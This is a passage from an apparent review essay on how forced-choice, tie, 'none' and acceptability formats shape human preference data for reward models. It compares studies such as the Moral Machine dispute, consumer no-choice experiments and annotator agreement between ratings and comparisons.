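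Many programming tools return the first item in a list when several are tied for the maximum. Under that rule, A would win every tie it was in, and C would win only when it beat both others outright. If all three answers were equally popular and each rating independently had a 65% chance of being an acceptance, A would win about 56 of the 107 prompts, B 31 and C 19. The order of the letters alone would produce the ranking that Chua and colleagues report.

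Giving ties to the first letter would also explain much of why C lost four out of every five of its acceptances when only winners were kept. Under that rule, C would lose by chance about three-quarters of the cases in which it had majority support, compared with about half if ties were broken at random. This doesn't prove that the researchers used the first-letter rule, but a ranking of wins means little unless it holds up when ties are broken in other ways.

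### A study without a forced-choice group

Chua and colleagues say that forced choices may create the agreement developers think they are measuring, because the data will always contain a winner if participants have to select one answer. Their study had no comparison group that had to choose, so it could not test this. We don't know what its 20 participants would have picked if they had been forced to choose, or how often they would have agreed. Other experiments do compare people who must choose with people who need not.

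The claim is also logically too strong, because forcing people to choose an answer does not guarantee that they choose the same one. If three people each pick one of three answers at random, they will all pick different ones 22% of the time (6 of the 27 possible combinations), which leaves no winner, and all pick the same one only 11% of the time.

Chua and colleagues also acknowledge that their study is a diagnostic exercise, not an estimate for Malaysia as a whole. They selected 44 of the 53 people who registered, to cover a range of ethnic groups and ages. Twenty remained after the task and the quality checks, and 15 of them were women. Each prompt had three raters, which is the minimum for a majority and gives only a crude picture of disagreement.

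They also suggest that 79% is probably an underestimate, because random assignment led some people to judge prompts about regions or ethnic groups other than their own. This is possible, but an outsider might just as easily accept an answer that an insider would find wrong or insulting. Some of the most divisive prompts may also be missing, because participants could skip prompts and the researchers kept only those that all three had answered.

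The percentage also depends on the number of raters. If 65% of a population accepted each answer, a study with 101 raters per prompt would find majority support for all three answers almost every time. The percentage would then be close to 100%, although people's opinions would be the same.

### Acceptance across political divides

A much larger American study recorded each person's position on the issue, which the Malaysian study could not do. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 people about controversial policies such as abortion and gun control. Each participant gave a position on four issues out of twenty and then rated one AI answer on each. One statement they rated was "I approve of this AI response", on a five-point scale from strongly disagree to strongly agree.

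The 200 prompts came from Reddit. Some were neutral, and others openly favored one side. Five AI models each wrote their usual answer to every prompt. The researchers also had one of the models write a separate answer arguing for each side, plus a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

On every issue, Stray and colleagues found an answer with high approval from both sides. Balanced answers did particularly well. On average, their approval differed by less than 5% between the two sides, and was less than 10% lower than approval for answers that took the participant's own side. So people like an answer better when it agrees with them, but many also approve of one that gives their opponents equal space.

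This is better evidence than the Malaysian study offers that people with opposing views can accept the same answer, because the researchers know the views were opposed. But it is evidence of common ground rather than of separate frames that each call for a different answer. If one balanced answer satisfies both sides, a developer who keeps only that answer may lose little.

Each participant saw only one answer per issue, so the study doesn't show whether people who approved of the balanced answer would also have approved of a one-sided one. The researchers calculated the approval score by converting the five possible replies into numbers from 0 to 1 and averaging them, so the score isn't the share of people who accept an answer. A score of 0.75 could mean that everyone mildly approved, or that three-quarters strongly approved and one-quarter strongly disapproved.

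Participants also rated whether the answer was fair, whether it was biased, whether it summarized the issue well and whether it included their own view. All these ratings were strongly correlated with approval, so the exact question mattered less than one might expect. This could mean that people have one overall reaction to a political answer, which shapes how they rate it on every question.

### Acceptable sets with an "uncertain" option

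*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) also includes sets of acceptable answers, though its purpose is quite different. It tests whether AI assistants set aside something they remember about a user when they should. In one example, a user who likes painfully spicy food asks what to order. She is either eating alone or sharing the bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The same four replies are used for both situations. One recommends extra chilies, two recommend something milder, and the last is about a pizza restaurant's delivery hours.

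To check their materials, the researchers had two annotators independently judge 400 such situations and select every acceptable reply. The annotators could also select none or mark a situation as uncertain, and the researchers recorded these two responses separately. This avoids a problem with the Malaysian ratings, where a participant who didn't know had to guess. At least one annotator was uncertain in only five of the 400 situations.

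The two annotators selected exactly the same set of replies in 62% of situations. To match, they had to agree on all four replies. They agreed on single replies 87.7% of the time, so if agreement on each reply were independent of the others, they would match on all four about 59% of the time (0.877 to the fourth power). Cohen's kappa for single replies was 0.73, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

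These annotators clearly agreed on which replies were acceptable, whereas the Malaysian totals could have arisen with almost no agreement. But the tasks are too different to compare directly. Lu and colleagues wrote their replies to fit or not fit the situation, and always included an off-topic one, which is easy to reject. The Malaysian prompts were about matters on which reasonable people disagree.

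Both annotators found no acceptable reply in 20 of the 400 situations, or 5%. At least one found none in 46, so they agreed in fewer than half of the cases where either rejected every reply. Of the 800 individual judgments, 66 rejected every reply, or about 8%, compared with 2% in Malaysia.

These failures matter because one of the benchmark's two tests has AI models choose among the four replies. In such a situation, a model may get credit for picking the least bad reply, although a person would have wanted something else. Lu and colleagues say these cases need review. They also caution that they revised 112 of the 400 situations before the annotators saw them, so the 5% describes the revised sample and not the 1,227 pairs on which they tested the models.

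## Does having to choose change what people say?

Testing whether forced choices change people's answers requires showing two groups the same options and letting only one group decline or treat the options as equal. The Malaysian study could not test this, but psychologists, marketing researchers and economists have run such experiments about self-driving cars and consumer goods.

### Whom should a self-driving car save?

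The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable accident. It gathered about 40 million decisions, each a choice between two outcomes that differed in features such as the victims' number, age, gender and social status. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature mattered. Visitors tended to save the young over the old, for example, and women over men.

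This format doesn't let visitors say that a car should ignore gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) therefore randomly assigned 2,352 people in the US and the UK to one of two questionnaires about how to program the cars. For each feature, 1,129 people had to choose which side to save, such as men or women. The other 1,223 could also answer that cars should treat both sides equally.

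In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose to treat men and women equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to seven of the eight questions, all except whether to save more people or fewer.

If everyone who wanted equal treatment had flipped a coin when forced to choose, at most about 51% of the first group would have saved women (half of the 97.9%, plus all of the other 2.1%). The actual figure was far higher. Chance decided who got which questionnaire, so the two groups should have held similar views. Most people therefore probably believe both that a car should ignore gender and that it should save the woman if it has to pick. The forced choice recorded only the second belief. A company that programmed its cars from the forced choices would give people a policy that almost all of them reject.

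The percentage is also a poor guide to how much people care. When two outcomes differ only in gender, even a very slight preference can determine which one a person chooses, and if most people share that preference, a large majority will choose the same outcome. The Bradley–Terry formula would still turn 87.7% into a gap of almost 2 between the scores.

### The Moral Machine researchers reply

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) agree that how researchers measure preferences can affect the results, but dispute how much this experiment shows. They point out that every Moral Machine scenario involved at least two features, so a visitor who thought age shouldn't count could ignore it and choose based on another feature. If millions had done so, the analysis would have found no preference about age.

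The statistical point is fair, but it assumes that people who want a feature ignored will ignore it themselves. The forced group casts doubt on that assumption. Its members had no second feature to go by, so they could only have shown indifference by answering at random, which they clearly didn't do.

Their second objection is that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, which made equal treatment sound more pleasant. An equally accurate third option would have been for the car to kill children and elderly people "indiscriminately". Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this in a second study, where they asked 843 Americans about cars that decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to save people who obey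 the law over people who break it.

According to Awad and colleagues, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions between the two studies. Differences between the participants may explain some of this drop, since the first study used samples meant to represent the US and UK populations and the second used workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Wording probably matters on several questions, but it can't explain the result on gender.

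The reply also presents new data. After 13 forced decisions, visitors could open a page with a slider for each of nine features, which they could drag towards one side or leave in the middle for equal treatment. On this page, 585,531 visitors moved at least one slider. The most common position was the middle for gender, fitness and social status, which agrees with the 2020 experiment. For age, visitors leaned towards saving the young and the middle was not the most common position, whereas about 80% of the participants in the 2020 experiment had wanted equal treatment.

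The sliders avoid the loaded wording but have their own bias. Each started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier forced choices, so anyone who wanted equality had to move it, just after making 13 decisions that pointed the other way. Awad and colleagues analyzed only the visitors who had moved a given slider, but the starting position could also have influenced those who moved it part of the way. The disagreement about age could therefore come from the starting positions, the wording of "treat equally", or both. Starting the sliders at random positions would have helped to separate these explanations.

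A forced choice can still reveal a desire for equality if one of the options offers it. In a third study, Bigman and Gray gave 993 Americans a forced choice about which of two cars should be allowed on the road. The first car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger, while the second's also depended on personal features such as age and gender. Of the respondents, 89.9% picked the first car.

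"Treat equally" was a new policy that people could prefer to both of the others. Adding it was more like adding answer C in the Malaysian independence example, which gives both dates with an explanation, than like letting annotators mark "1957" and "1963" as a tie.

### When people may choose nothing

Marketing researchers have studied a different extra option, buying nothing. Dhar and Simonson (2003), in *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice*, compared people who had to choose a product with people who could choose none. They found that the option to choose none changed the products' relative shares. Products that were average in every respect lost proportionally more than the others. The option also weakened the compromise effect, which is people's tendency to favor a product that lies between two extremes.

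Suppose 100 people have to choose a camera, and 30 pick the cheap one, 40 the mid-range one and 30 the expensive one. Suppose another 100 people are allowed to decline, and 20 do.

| | Cheap | Mid-range | Expensive | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must choose | 30 | 40 | 30 | – |
| "None" takes support in proportion | 24 | 32 | 24 | 20 |
| "None" takes mostly from the middle | 27 | 26 | 27 | 20 |

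These invented numbers show why the pattern matters. In the second row, the forced choices rank the cameras correctly and leave out only how many people want none of them. In the third row, the camera that won the forced choice comes last.

The formulas behind reward models predict the second row because they set the ratio of the probability of choosing A to that of choosing B at exp(a) / exp(b), whether or not the annotator can also reject both.

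Relative shares can change without anyone changing their mind about the cameras. People who would have bought the mid-range camera may have been the most likely to decline, while everyone else chose as before. Alternatively, the chance to decline may change how people choose. *Rejectable Choice Sets*, a marketing paper, argues for this second explanation, proposing that a no-choice option can alter people's choices even if they don't select it. One plausible reason is that someone who can reject every product has to consider whether each is good enough, as well as which is best.

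People may also choose "none" when they find several products acceptable. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, retell a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookstore to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, couldn't decide between them and bought neither. He would happily have bought either one if it had been the only one there. Both were acceptable to him, but a researcher who recorded only that he bought nothing would have thought neither was.

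The consumer results may not apply elsewhere. Dhar and Simonson found that a no-choice option strengthens the attraction effect, in which more people choose a product when a clearly inferior version is also offered. But most demonstrations of the effect reduce each product to a couple of numbers, such as a television with a picture quality of 7.3 and a price of $390. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) reported knowing of only five studies that had found the effect with more realistic options. Language model answers are even harder to reduce to a couple of numbers than those options are.

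### Are free choices more consistent?

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested whether people contradict themselves less when they don't have to choose. Participants at the University of St Andrews saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. Some had to choose a headset from every menu, while others could also select "I'm not choosing now". One in four won a headset from a randomly drawn menu. Winners who had declined to choose from that menu lost 50 pence or £1 from their cash payment, depending on the experiment, and winners who changed an earlier choice lost £4 or £6.

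About a third of the people who could decline to choose did so at least once, and these people declined on nearly half of their menus. Some people made reversals, picking headset X over Y from one menu but Y over X from another. Of the 128 people who had to choose, 57% made no reversals, compared with 71% of the 154 who could decline (p = 0.018).

The gap was about 14 points in each of the two experiments, but it was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled them. They had excluded 58 people, all from the group that could decline, for declining even when a menu contained just one headset. This could have biased the comparison, but the gap is slightly larger with these people included, at 56% against 72%, according to the paper's online supplement.

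A more serious problem is that people who make fewer choices have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Eight people made at most two choices. To correct for this, the researchers simulated people who chose at random from the same menus. Almost no simulated people passed the test when they had to choose from every menu, but about 10% did when they chose only from the menus where real participants had made a choice. Subtracting these shares from the real participants' pass rates reduces the gap from 14 points to 4. This correction is arguably too strict, because someone who declines every menu adds a zero to the group's score instead of being left out of the comparison. The benefit is therefore probably between 4 and 14 points.

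At the end of the experiment, participants completed a questionnaire about how indecisive they were. Among the least indecisive third, 70% of those who had to choose made no reversals, compared with 72% of those who could decline. Among the most indecisive third, the figures were 47% and 78%. Forcing a choice seems to produce contradictions mainly in people who find choosing hard, although taking part in the experiment could have influenced how they described themselves.

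Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran a third experiment in Alicante, in which people chose between pairs of lotteries, a format closer to the one usually used for human feedback. Some participants could decline to choose and others could not. Overall, the two groups did not differ significantly in consistency.

### Equally good, or impossible to compare?

Someone who declines to choose between two options may find them equally good or may be unable to compare them. Economists call the first indifference and the second incomparability, and a forced choice records either one as a preference.

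Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, explains how forcing indifferent people to choose can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose Anna wants her town to plant trees, while Basel and Cora like trees and a playground equally. If each must name one project, and Basel and Cora both happen to name the playground, it wins by two votes to one. Nobody prefers it, and Anna is worse off. If Basel and Cora could name both projects, the trees would win by three votes to two.

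To measure indifference, he let 138 people choose as many options as they liked from each of 50 menus of gift cards. If they chose only some of a menu's options, they could later pick one of these and keep a full cash payment. If they chose all of them, they received one at random. This gave people a reason to select only the options they liked best, and to select everything only if they didn't mind which they got. They chose both options on 16% of the menus of two, and more than one option on 54% of the menus of three and 71% of the menus of four.

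These figures are not acceptance rates, because a participant who would be content with three gift cards but likes one best should select only that one. The Malaysian participants, by contrast, could accept an answer they liked less than another.

The participants' choices were also quite noisy. On average, nearly 11 of a person's 50 choices had to be set aside before the rest fitted a stable ranking that allowed ties. The test is demanding because the person has to select exactly the right set each time. For 100 people, setting aside 15 or fewer choices was enough, and 83% of these people were indifferent between at least one pair of options.

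In *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, Bouacida (2021) also let people choose several options, in this case tasks. He paid a small bonus for each additional task they selected, then assigned them one of the selected tasks at random. The bonus gives indifferent people a reason to say so. It could also lead someone with a very slight preference between two tasks to select both, so the size of the bonus partly determines what counts as indifference.

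Neither experiment was designed to distinguish indifference from incomparability. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose an annotator can't choose between "1957" and "1963" as the date of Malaysia's independence, and the researcher makes "1963" a little more useful by adding the month. If the annotator had thought the answers equally good, she should now choose "1963". If she couldn't compare them because she didn't know which country the question meant, she will still be unable to choose.

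Danan and Ziegelmeyer used this idea in an experiment described by Costa-Gomes and colleagues. Participants could commit to a lottery or a fixed sum of cash, or wait a week and then choose between the two. Committing to either option earned them a slightly better version of it. Someone who was indifferent should have taken the better version, so the experimenters interpreted waiting as a sign that the person couldn't compare the lottery with the cash.

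Even this test's results can be explained another way, because some people enjoy leaving a decision to chance. In another experiment the paper describes, Cettolin and Riedl let people choose between two bets or have a random device choose. Half of the participants used the device more than once. Of these, half would never pay a small amount to use it, which fits an inability to compare the bets. About a third of them would always pay, which suggests that they valued the randomness itself.

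The improvement also has to be large enough for an annotator to notice. Otherwise, she will seem unable to compare two answers that she actually finds equally good. But if it is too large, it will settle the choice even for someone who slightly preferred the other answer.

### When there is no preference to record

An annotator may also have no view at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many responses in preference data come from annotators with no view. They call an answer without an opinion behind it a non-attitude, and one that the annotator makes up on the spot a constructed preference. A third kind of response, the measurement artifact, arises for example when one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A genuine preference should stay the same when researchers repeat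 or reword the question.

The term "non-attitude" comes from research on public opinion. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their answers to the same questions at another time. Later research found that adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the distribution of answers, which suggests that some people had been answering without an opinion.

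Ghafouri and colleagues accept that annotators probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from. They worry most about unfamiliar or value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is politically neutral.

In one analysis of two sets of human feedback, removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. This shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the remaining majority is right or that the removed annotators had no opinions. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close verdicts, so the 18.6% needs to be compared with that baseline. The verdicts and ratings also concern harm, not which of two answers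 is better, so the result is not specific to forced choices.

The main test that Ghafouri and colleagues propose for non-attitudes is to ask the same question again, and they recommend excluding such responses or giving them less weight. With forced choices, this could remove the wrong data. An annotator who thinks two answers are equally excellent may pick A on Monday and B on Thursday, although she has a firm opinion that either would do. The small-improvement test would help to identify her:

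| Her view of A and B | If she must choose twice | If B then improves slightly |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly prefers A | A both times | Still A |
| Finds them equally good | May switch | Chooses B |
| Cannot compare them | May switch | May still switch |
| Has no view | May switch | May still switch |

The test does not distinguish between the last two rows. An annotator who understands both answers but can't weigh accuracy against kindness may respond like one who didn't understand the question, so a researcher would have to ask annotators for their reasons to tell the two apart. Someone with no view may also give the same answer every time, for example by always choosing whichever comes first. Repeating the question would expose this habit only if the order of the answers were swapped.

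### From cars and headsets to model answers

None of the experiments that compared forced and free choices used answers from a language model. One lesson from the Moral Machine dispute probably still applies to such answers, because it depends more on the format of the question than on its subject. When annotators find two answers equally good but have to choose one, they may not choose at random. If most of them lean slightly towards the longer answer, it will win by a large majority, and the reward model will learn a large difference in score where the annotators saw almost none. How often this happens with model answers is unknown.

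The finding that a no-choice option takes support mostly from average products is less certain to apply to annotators' choices between answers. If it does apply, forced choices may exaggerate the appeal of cautious, middle-of-the-road answers. But a compromise needs an option on either side of it, so the compromise effect can't arise when annotators compare two answers, as they usually do. It could arise when they rank four to nine answers at once, as they did for InstructGPT. Researchers could test this by giving the same answers to two groups of annotators and letting only one group reject them all.

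The consistency results are harder to apply to preference data. The headset experiments could detect reversals because the same five products appeared on many menus. An annotator who sees each pair of answers only once can't reverse a choice, so ordinary preference data can't show whether forcing a choice made her less consistent. The benefit of not forcing a choice might also fade with practice. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found some evidence that people who had to choose became more consistent as the experiment went on, perhaps because they worked out what they liked. An annotator who sees new prompts all day may not get the chance to do that.

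Incentives also differ. Participants in the headset experiments had to pay to decline, which gave them a reason to reserve that option for hard choices. An annotator who is paid per task could save work by clicking "I cannot tell" instead of reading two long answers carefully. Some people who used the option would be undecided and others would be in a hurry, and the headset results don't indicate how many there would be of each.

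## Are independent ratings less reliable than comparisons?

Developers often choose comparisons because they expect people to compare answers more reliably than they rate them. Christiano and colleagues gave this reason in 2017, and later projects repeated it.

One argument for the claim is that a comparison needs no shared scale. Suppose a strict annotator rates the answers "1957" and "1963" at 4 and 3 out of 7, and a lenient annotator rates them at 6 and 5. They are two points apart on each answer, yet both prefer "1957". If a rating is the answer's quality minus the annotator's strictness s, subtracting one rating from the other removes the strictness:

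(a − s) − (b − s) = a − b

Comparisons can also separate answers that would get the same rating. An annotator who would give two answers a 5 may still notice that one is slightly more useful.

Ratings can also avoid the effect of differences in strictness if the same annotator rates both answers. But if the strict annotator rates only "1957" and the lenient one rates only "1963", the ratings are 4 and 5, so "1963" appears better although both annotators prefer "1957". Even when one annotator rates both answers, each rating contains some error, and subtracting one from the other combines the two errors. In theory, direct comparisons should therefore be more precise.

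### The same annotators in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course. The study used 720 dialogues from an Anthropic data set, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, each with two answers. In one task, annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer and said whether it was a little or much better, or they chose neither. Two annotators judged each dialogue. Each annotator did both tasks on the same dialogues, at different times and in a different order.

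The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between annotators) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Because differences between ratings are squared, a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point disagreement.

Kappa was 0.48 for the ratings and 0.43 for the comparisons, which doesn't support the belief that people agree more when they compare. But the two figures are not quite like for like. Ratings get credit when annotators agree that an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another, which comparisons never test. It is fairer to turn each annotator's two ratings into a preference and see how often two annotators prefer the same answer:

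| | Preferences worked out from ratings | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Same result (including no preference) | 54% | 59% |
| Only one annotator had a preference | 32% | 22% |
| Opposite preferences | 14% | 19% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Annotators who compared answers directly agreed with each other slightly more often than those who rated answers independently, but they also contradicted each other slightly more often, because fewer of them called a tie. Neither format was clearly more reliable.

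Dsouza and Kovatchev also report that kappa rises to about 0.7 in both formats when they exclude items on which annotators differed by at least three points. This is weak evidence of quality, since removing the biggest disagreements is bound to raise agreement.

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, also found similar agreement among raters in the two formats. In the written-answer part of their study, participants rated two answers to a prompt on a slider from 1 to 100, without seeing the number, and then chose one or called a tie. Agreement was 0.23 for the ratings and 0.22 for the choices on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like kappa but works with any number of raters. The two results are not independent, because participants made each choice after rating the same answers.

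Reliability seems to depend more on what annotators have to judge than on the format. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), human raters answered several questions about a set of comments. Alpha was 0.81 for whether a comment was respectful but 0.54 for a question about status. That gap is much wider than any difference between formats in the other two studies.

### Does one person give the same verdict in both formats?

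Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared each annotator's ratings with her own direct comparisons. The two formats gave the same preference for 60% of the dialogues. For another 28%, only one format showed a preference, and for the remaining 12% the preferences were opposite. They conclude that the formats may measure different things.

On the full data set, annotators agreed with themselves across formats (kappa 0.50) more than they agreed with each other within either format (0.38 and 0.40), so a 60% match is less poor than it sounds. Nobody did the same task twice, so there is no way to tell how many of the mismatches would have occurred without a change of format.

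The researchers then converted the ratings to the scale used for comparisons and pooled both kinds of judgment. Alpha was 0.44 for the comparisons alone and 0.45 for the pool. If the formats measured very different things, adding the ratings should have lowered alpha, although the pool includes each annotator twice, which tends to raise agreement.

The items that caused strong disagreement were mostly different in the two formats. Annotators were at least three points apart on about 10% of ratings and 13% of comparisons. The overlap between these two groups of items was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical groups. Unrelated groups of that size would overlap by about 0.11, so a few items were probably divisive in both formats. A developer who removes "ambiguous" items from a data set will remove different ones depending on the task. Some of the disagreements may also have been slips that would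 not recur if the same people repeated the task.

### Where an earlier figure of 60% disagreement comes from

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found that preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with direct comparisons for about 60% of pairs. The study used 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk rated the answers from 1 to 7, and another thirteen compared them, with "equal" as an option. Four workers judged each item, and the researchers combined the judgments of three of them.

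The 60% includes every pair that one format called equal and the other did not:

| Result | Share of the 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats agree | 40.6% |
| Equal in the ratings, but one answer wins the comparison | 27.5% |
| One answer has a higher rating, but the comparison is equal | 17.5% |
| The formats favor opposite answers | 14.2% |

The two formats produced opposite winners for only about 14% of pairs, close to the 12% that Dsouza and Kovatchev found. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time. Many other agreement figures depend just as heavily on how researchers count ties. *MindTailor* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people agreed on about 63% of comparisons with ties included, and about 81% when the researchers left out every pair that either person had called a tie.

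Even allowing for the ties, the agreement was weak. The ratings and comparisons matched on 40.6% of pairs, only a little more than the 33% expected if they had been unrelated but produced the same totals.

The difference in format may not be why ratings and comparisons disagree. Different people did the two tasks, and workers who used the same format did not agree much either. Bansal and colleagues measured agreement within the comparison task by checking one worker's answer against the combined verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal". Agreement was 62.7%. The same scoring gives 63.1% for agreement between ratings and comparisons, though here each side combined several people's judgments, which favors higher agreement.

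The rating task was also at a disadvantage because workers rated answers one at a time. The two ratings in a pair may have come from different people, and any difference in their strictness could then affect which answer scored higher. In another test, annotators saw both answers side by side and rated each from 1 to 7. The preferences from these ratings disagreed with those from the separate ratings for 58% of pairs. Two sets of ratings on the same scale disagreed about as much as ratings and comparisons did. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing the answers together may have changed what annotators paid attention to, but the judgments may simply have been unstable.

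Some evidence suggests that people apply different criteria in the two tasks. In one example, workers who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while workers who rated the answers separately marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the instructions. But the pairs on which the formats disagreed were also rated closer in quality, and small errors are more likely to change the winner of a close pair.

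### Did the format change which model won?

Bansal and colleagues also trained reward models on ratings and on comparisons from GPT-3.5-Turbo instead of people. For each of 553 new prompts, Alpaca wrote 64 answers and each reward model picked the best. People then judged the selected answers against answers from an older OpenAI model, some by rating and some by comparing. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca's win rate.

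| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on comparisons | Reward model trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +11.2 | +5.3 |
| Ratings | about +4 | +5.0 |

Each kind of evaluation favored the reward model trained on the same kind of judgment. But the rating-trained model's advantage in the second row is only about one point, and a win rate based on 553 prompts has a margin of error of up to four points. The ratings therefore show that the comparison-trained model's large lead disappeared, but not that the rating-trained model was better.

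Ties may account for part of the change. Each tie counted as half a win, so if ratings produced more ties, as they did in the earlier data, every win rate would have moved towards 50% and the gaps would have narrowed. But more ties would have shrunk both gains, and the rating-trained model's gain hardly changed. A team that reports only one kind of evaluation could therefore reach a conclusion that the other kind would not support.

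### Asking the same people again

A repeat test would show how much people's judgments change when the format stays the same. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes one for comparisons. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Ten participants came back three days later and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

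| First judgment | Preferred the same answer again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68% |

Participants who moved to "about the same" count as having changed, so not all of the remaining 32% reversed their preference. With only 29 slight preferences, coin flips could have produced the 59%, and the gap between 59% and 74% could also be due to chance.

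A repeat rate understates how firm a preference is, because both judgments contain error. If someone picks answer A with probability p each time, and there are no ties, she makes the same choice twice with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

For p = 0.8, the chance of repeating a choice is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. So a person who repeats her choice 68% of the time may favor one answer by four to one. On the same assumptions, slight preferences correspond to p = 0.71 and strong ones to p = 0.85.

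The difference matters when a repeat rate is used as a ceiling on reward model accuracy. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes its model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate. But the model has to predict only one noisy judgment, while a repeat test compares two. If all the strong preferences were equally likely to change on a repeat, a perfect model could reach 85%. If some never changed and the rest were coin flips, it could reach only 74%. The limit is probably somewhere in between.

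Choices between near-equal answers are likely to be even less stable when annotators can't declare a tie. In the full study, participants called 148 of 821 pairs "about the same". A forced choice would have recorded each of those as a win for one answer, just like a strong preference. Close calls were common even though the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences. The researchers kept only 291 pairs with a clear preference to train and test their model.

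Unstable choices don't necessarily mislead a reward model. If annotators pick at random between two equally good answers, each wins about half the time, and a Bradley–Terry model trained on enough of these choices learns a gap near zero. But a single choice provides very little information, and a slight preference that annotators share can still produce a large majority, as in the self-driving car experiment.

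*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that qualified human evaluators were often inconsistent when they compared complex, high-quality answers. One person saw each pair in one order and another saw it in the reverse order, so the figures include differences of opinion between people as well as each person's own inconsistency.

There is less evidence on repeated ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of answers on a five-point scale, then rated the same pairs again after a long delay. Their ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points. This suggests that people can use a rating scale consistently, but similarity may be easier to judge than quality. A small average change could also reverse a close preference or move an answer across someone's acceptance threshold.

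### Same ranking, different thresholds

Acceptability ratings have a weakness that comparisons avoid, which is that people draw the line in different places. Take three annotators who judge the answers "1957" (A), "1963" (B) and both dates with an explanation (C) on a private scale from 1 to 7:

| Annotator | Her view of A, B, C | Ranking | Accepts from | Acceptable set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | 5, 4, 6 | C, A, B | 4 | A, B and C |
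| Divya | 5, 4, 6 | C, A, B | 6 | C |
| Farah | 5, 6, 4 | B, A, C | 4 | A, B and C |

Mei and Divya have identical opinions of the answers and would agree on every comparison, but they give the same acceptability rating only to C. Mei and Farah would disagree on every comparison, yet they accept the same answers. Agreement on acceptability is therefore not a reliable sign of whether two people rank the answers the same way.

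Whether Divya's strictness is an error depends on what the developer wants to know. If she would be unhappy with the bare "1957", her rejection helps the developer estimate how many people the answer would satisfy. But if she would be content with it and rejects it because she takes "acceptable" to mean "excellent", her rejection reflects the wording of the task more than the answer. The developer can't tell which is true from her ratings alone.

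Differences in annotators' thresholds also make prompts hard to compare when only a few annotators rate each prompt. Suppose half of a study's annotators are lenient and accept 90% of answers, while the other half are strict and accept 40%. The average is 65%, as in the Malaysian study. If three annotators are assigned at random to each prompt, about one prompt in eight will get only strict annotators, and another one in eight will get only lenient ones. Even if the answers were equally good, the strict groups would accept 40% of them on average and the lenient groups 90%.

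### Saying yes to everything

An annotator may also accept answers out of habit. Survey researchers use the term "acquiescence" for the tendency to agree regardless of the question. If annotators often do this, yes-or-no questions will make answers look more acceptable than they are.

Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, looked for this among students at Washington State University. Some students were asked to check every item on a list that applied. Others had to answer yes or no for each item, which survey researchers call "forced choice". Across 16 comparisons, students selected an average of 4.1 items from the check-all lists and 5.0 when they had to answer for each item. The lists averaged 12.5 items, so the share selected rose from about 33% to 40%. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No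 Item Formats* gives the difference in this study as 0.8%, which is far too low, so its figures understate the effect of a yes-or-no grid.

The extra yeses could come from acquiescence or from closer attention. In the web surveys, answering yes or no for each item took students about two and a half times as long as using a check-all list, which seems too large a difference for the additional clicks alone to explain. Students who spent longer than average on a check-all list selected 5.6 items, compared with 3.7 for the faster ones. The faster students also tended to favor items near the top of the list. This suggests that people who use check-all lists often stop before they have considered every item.

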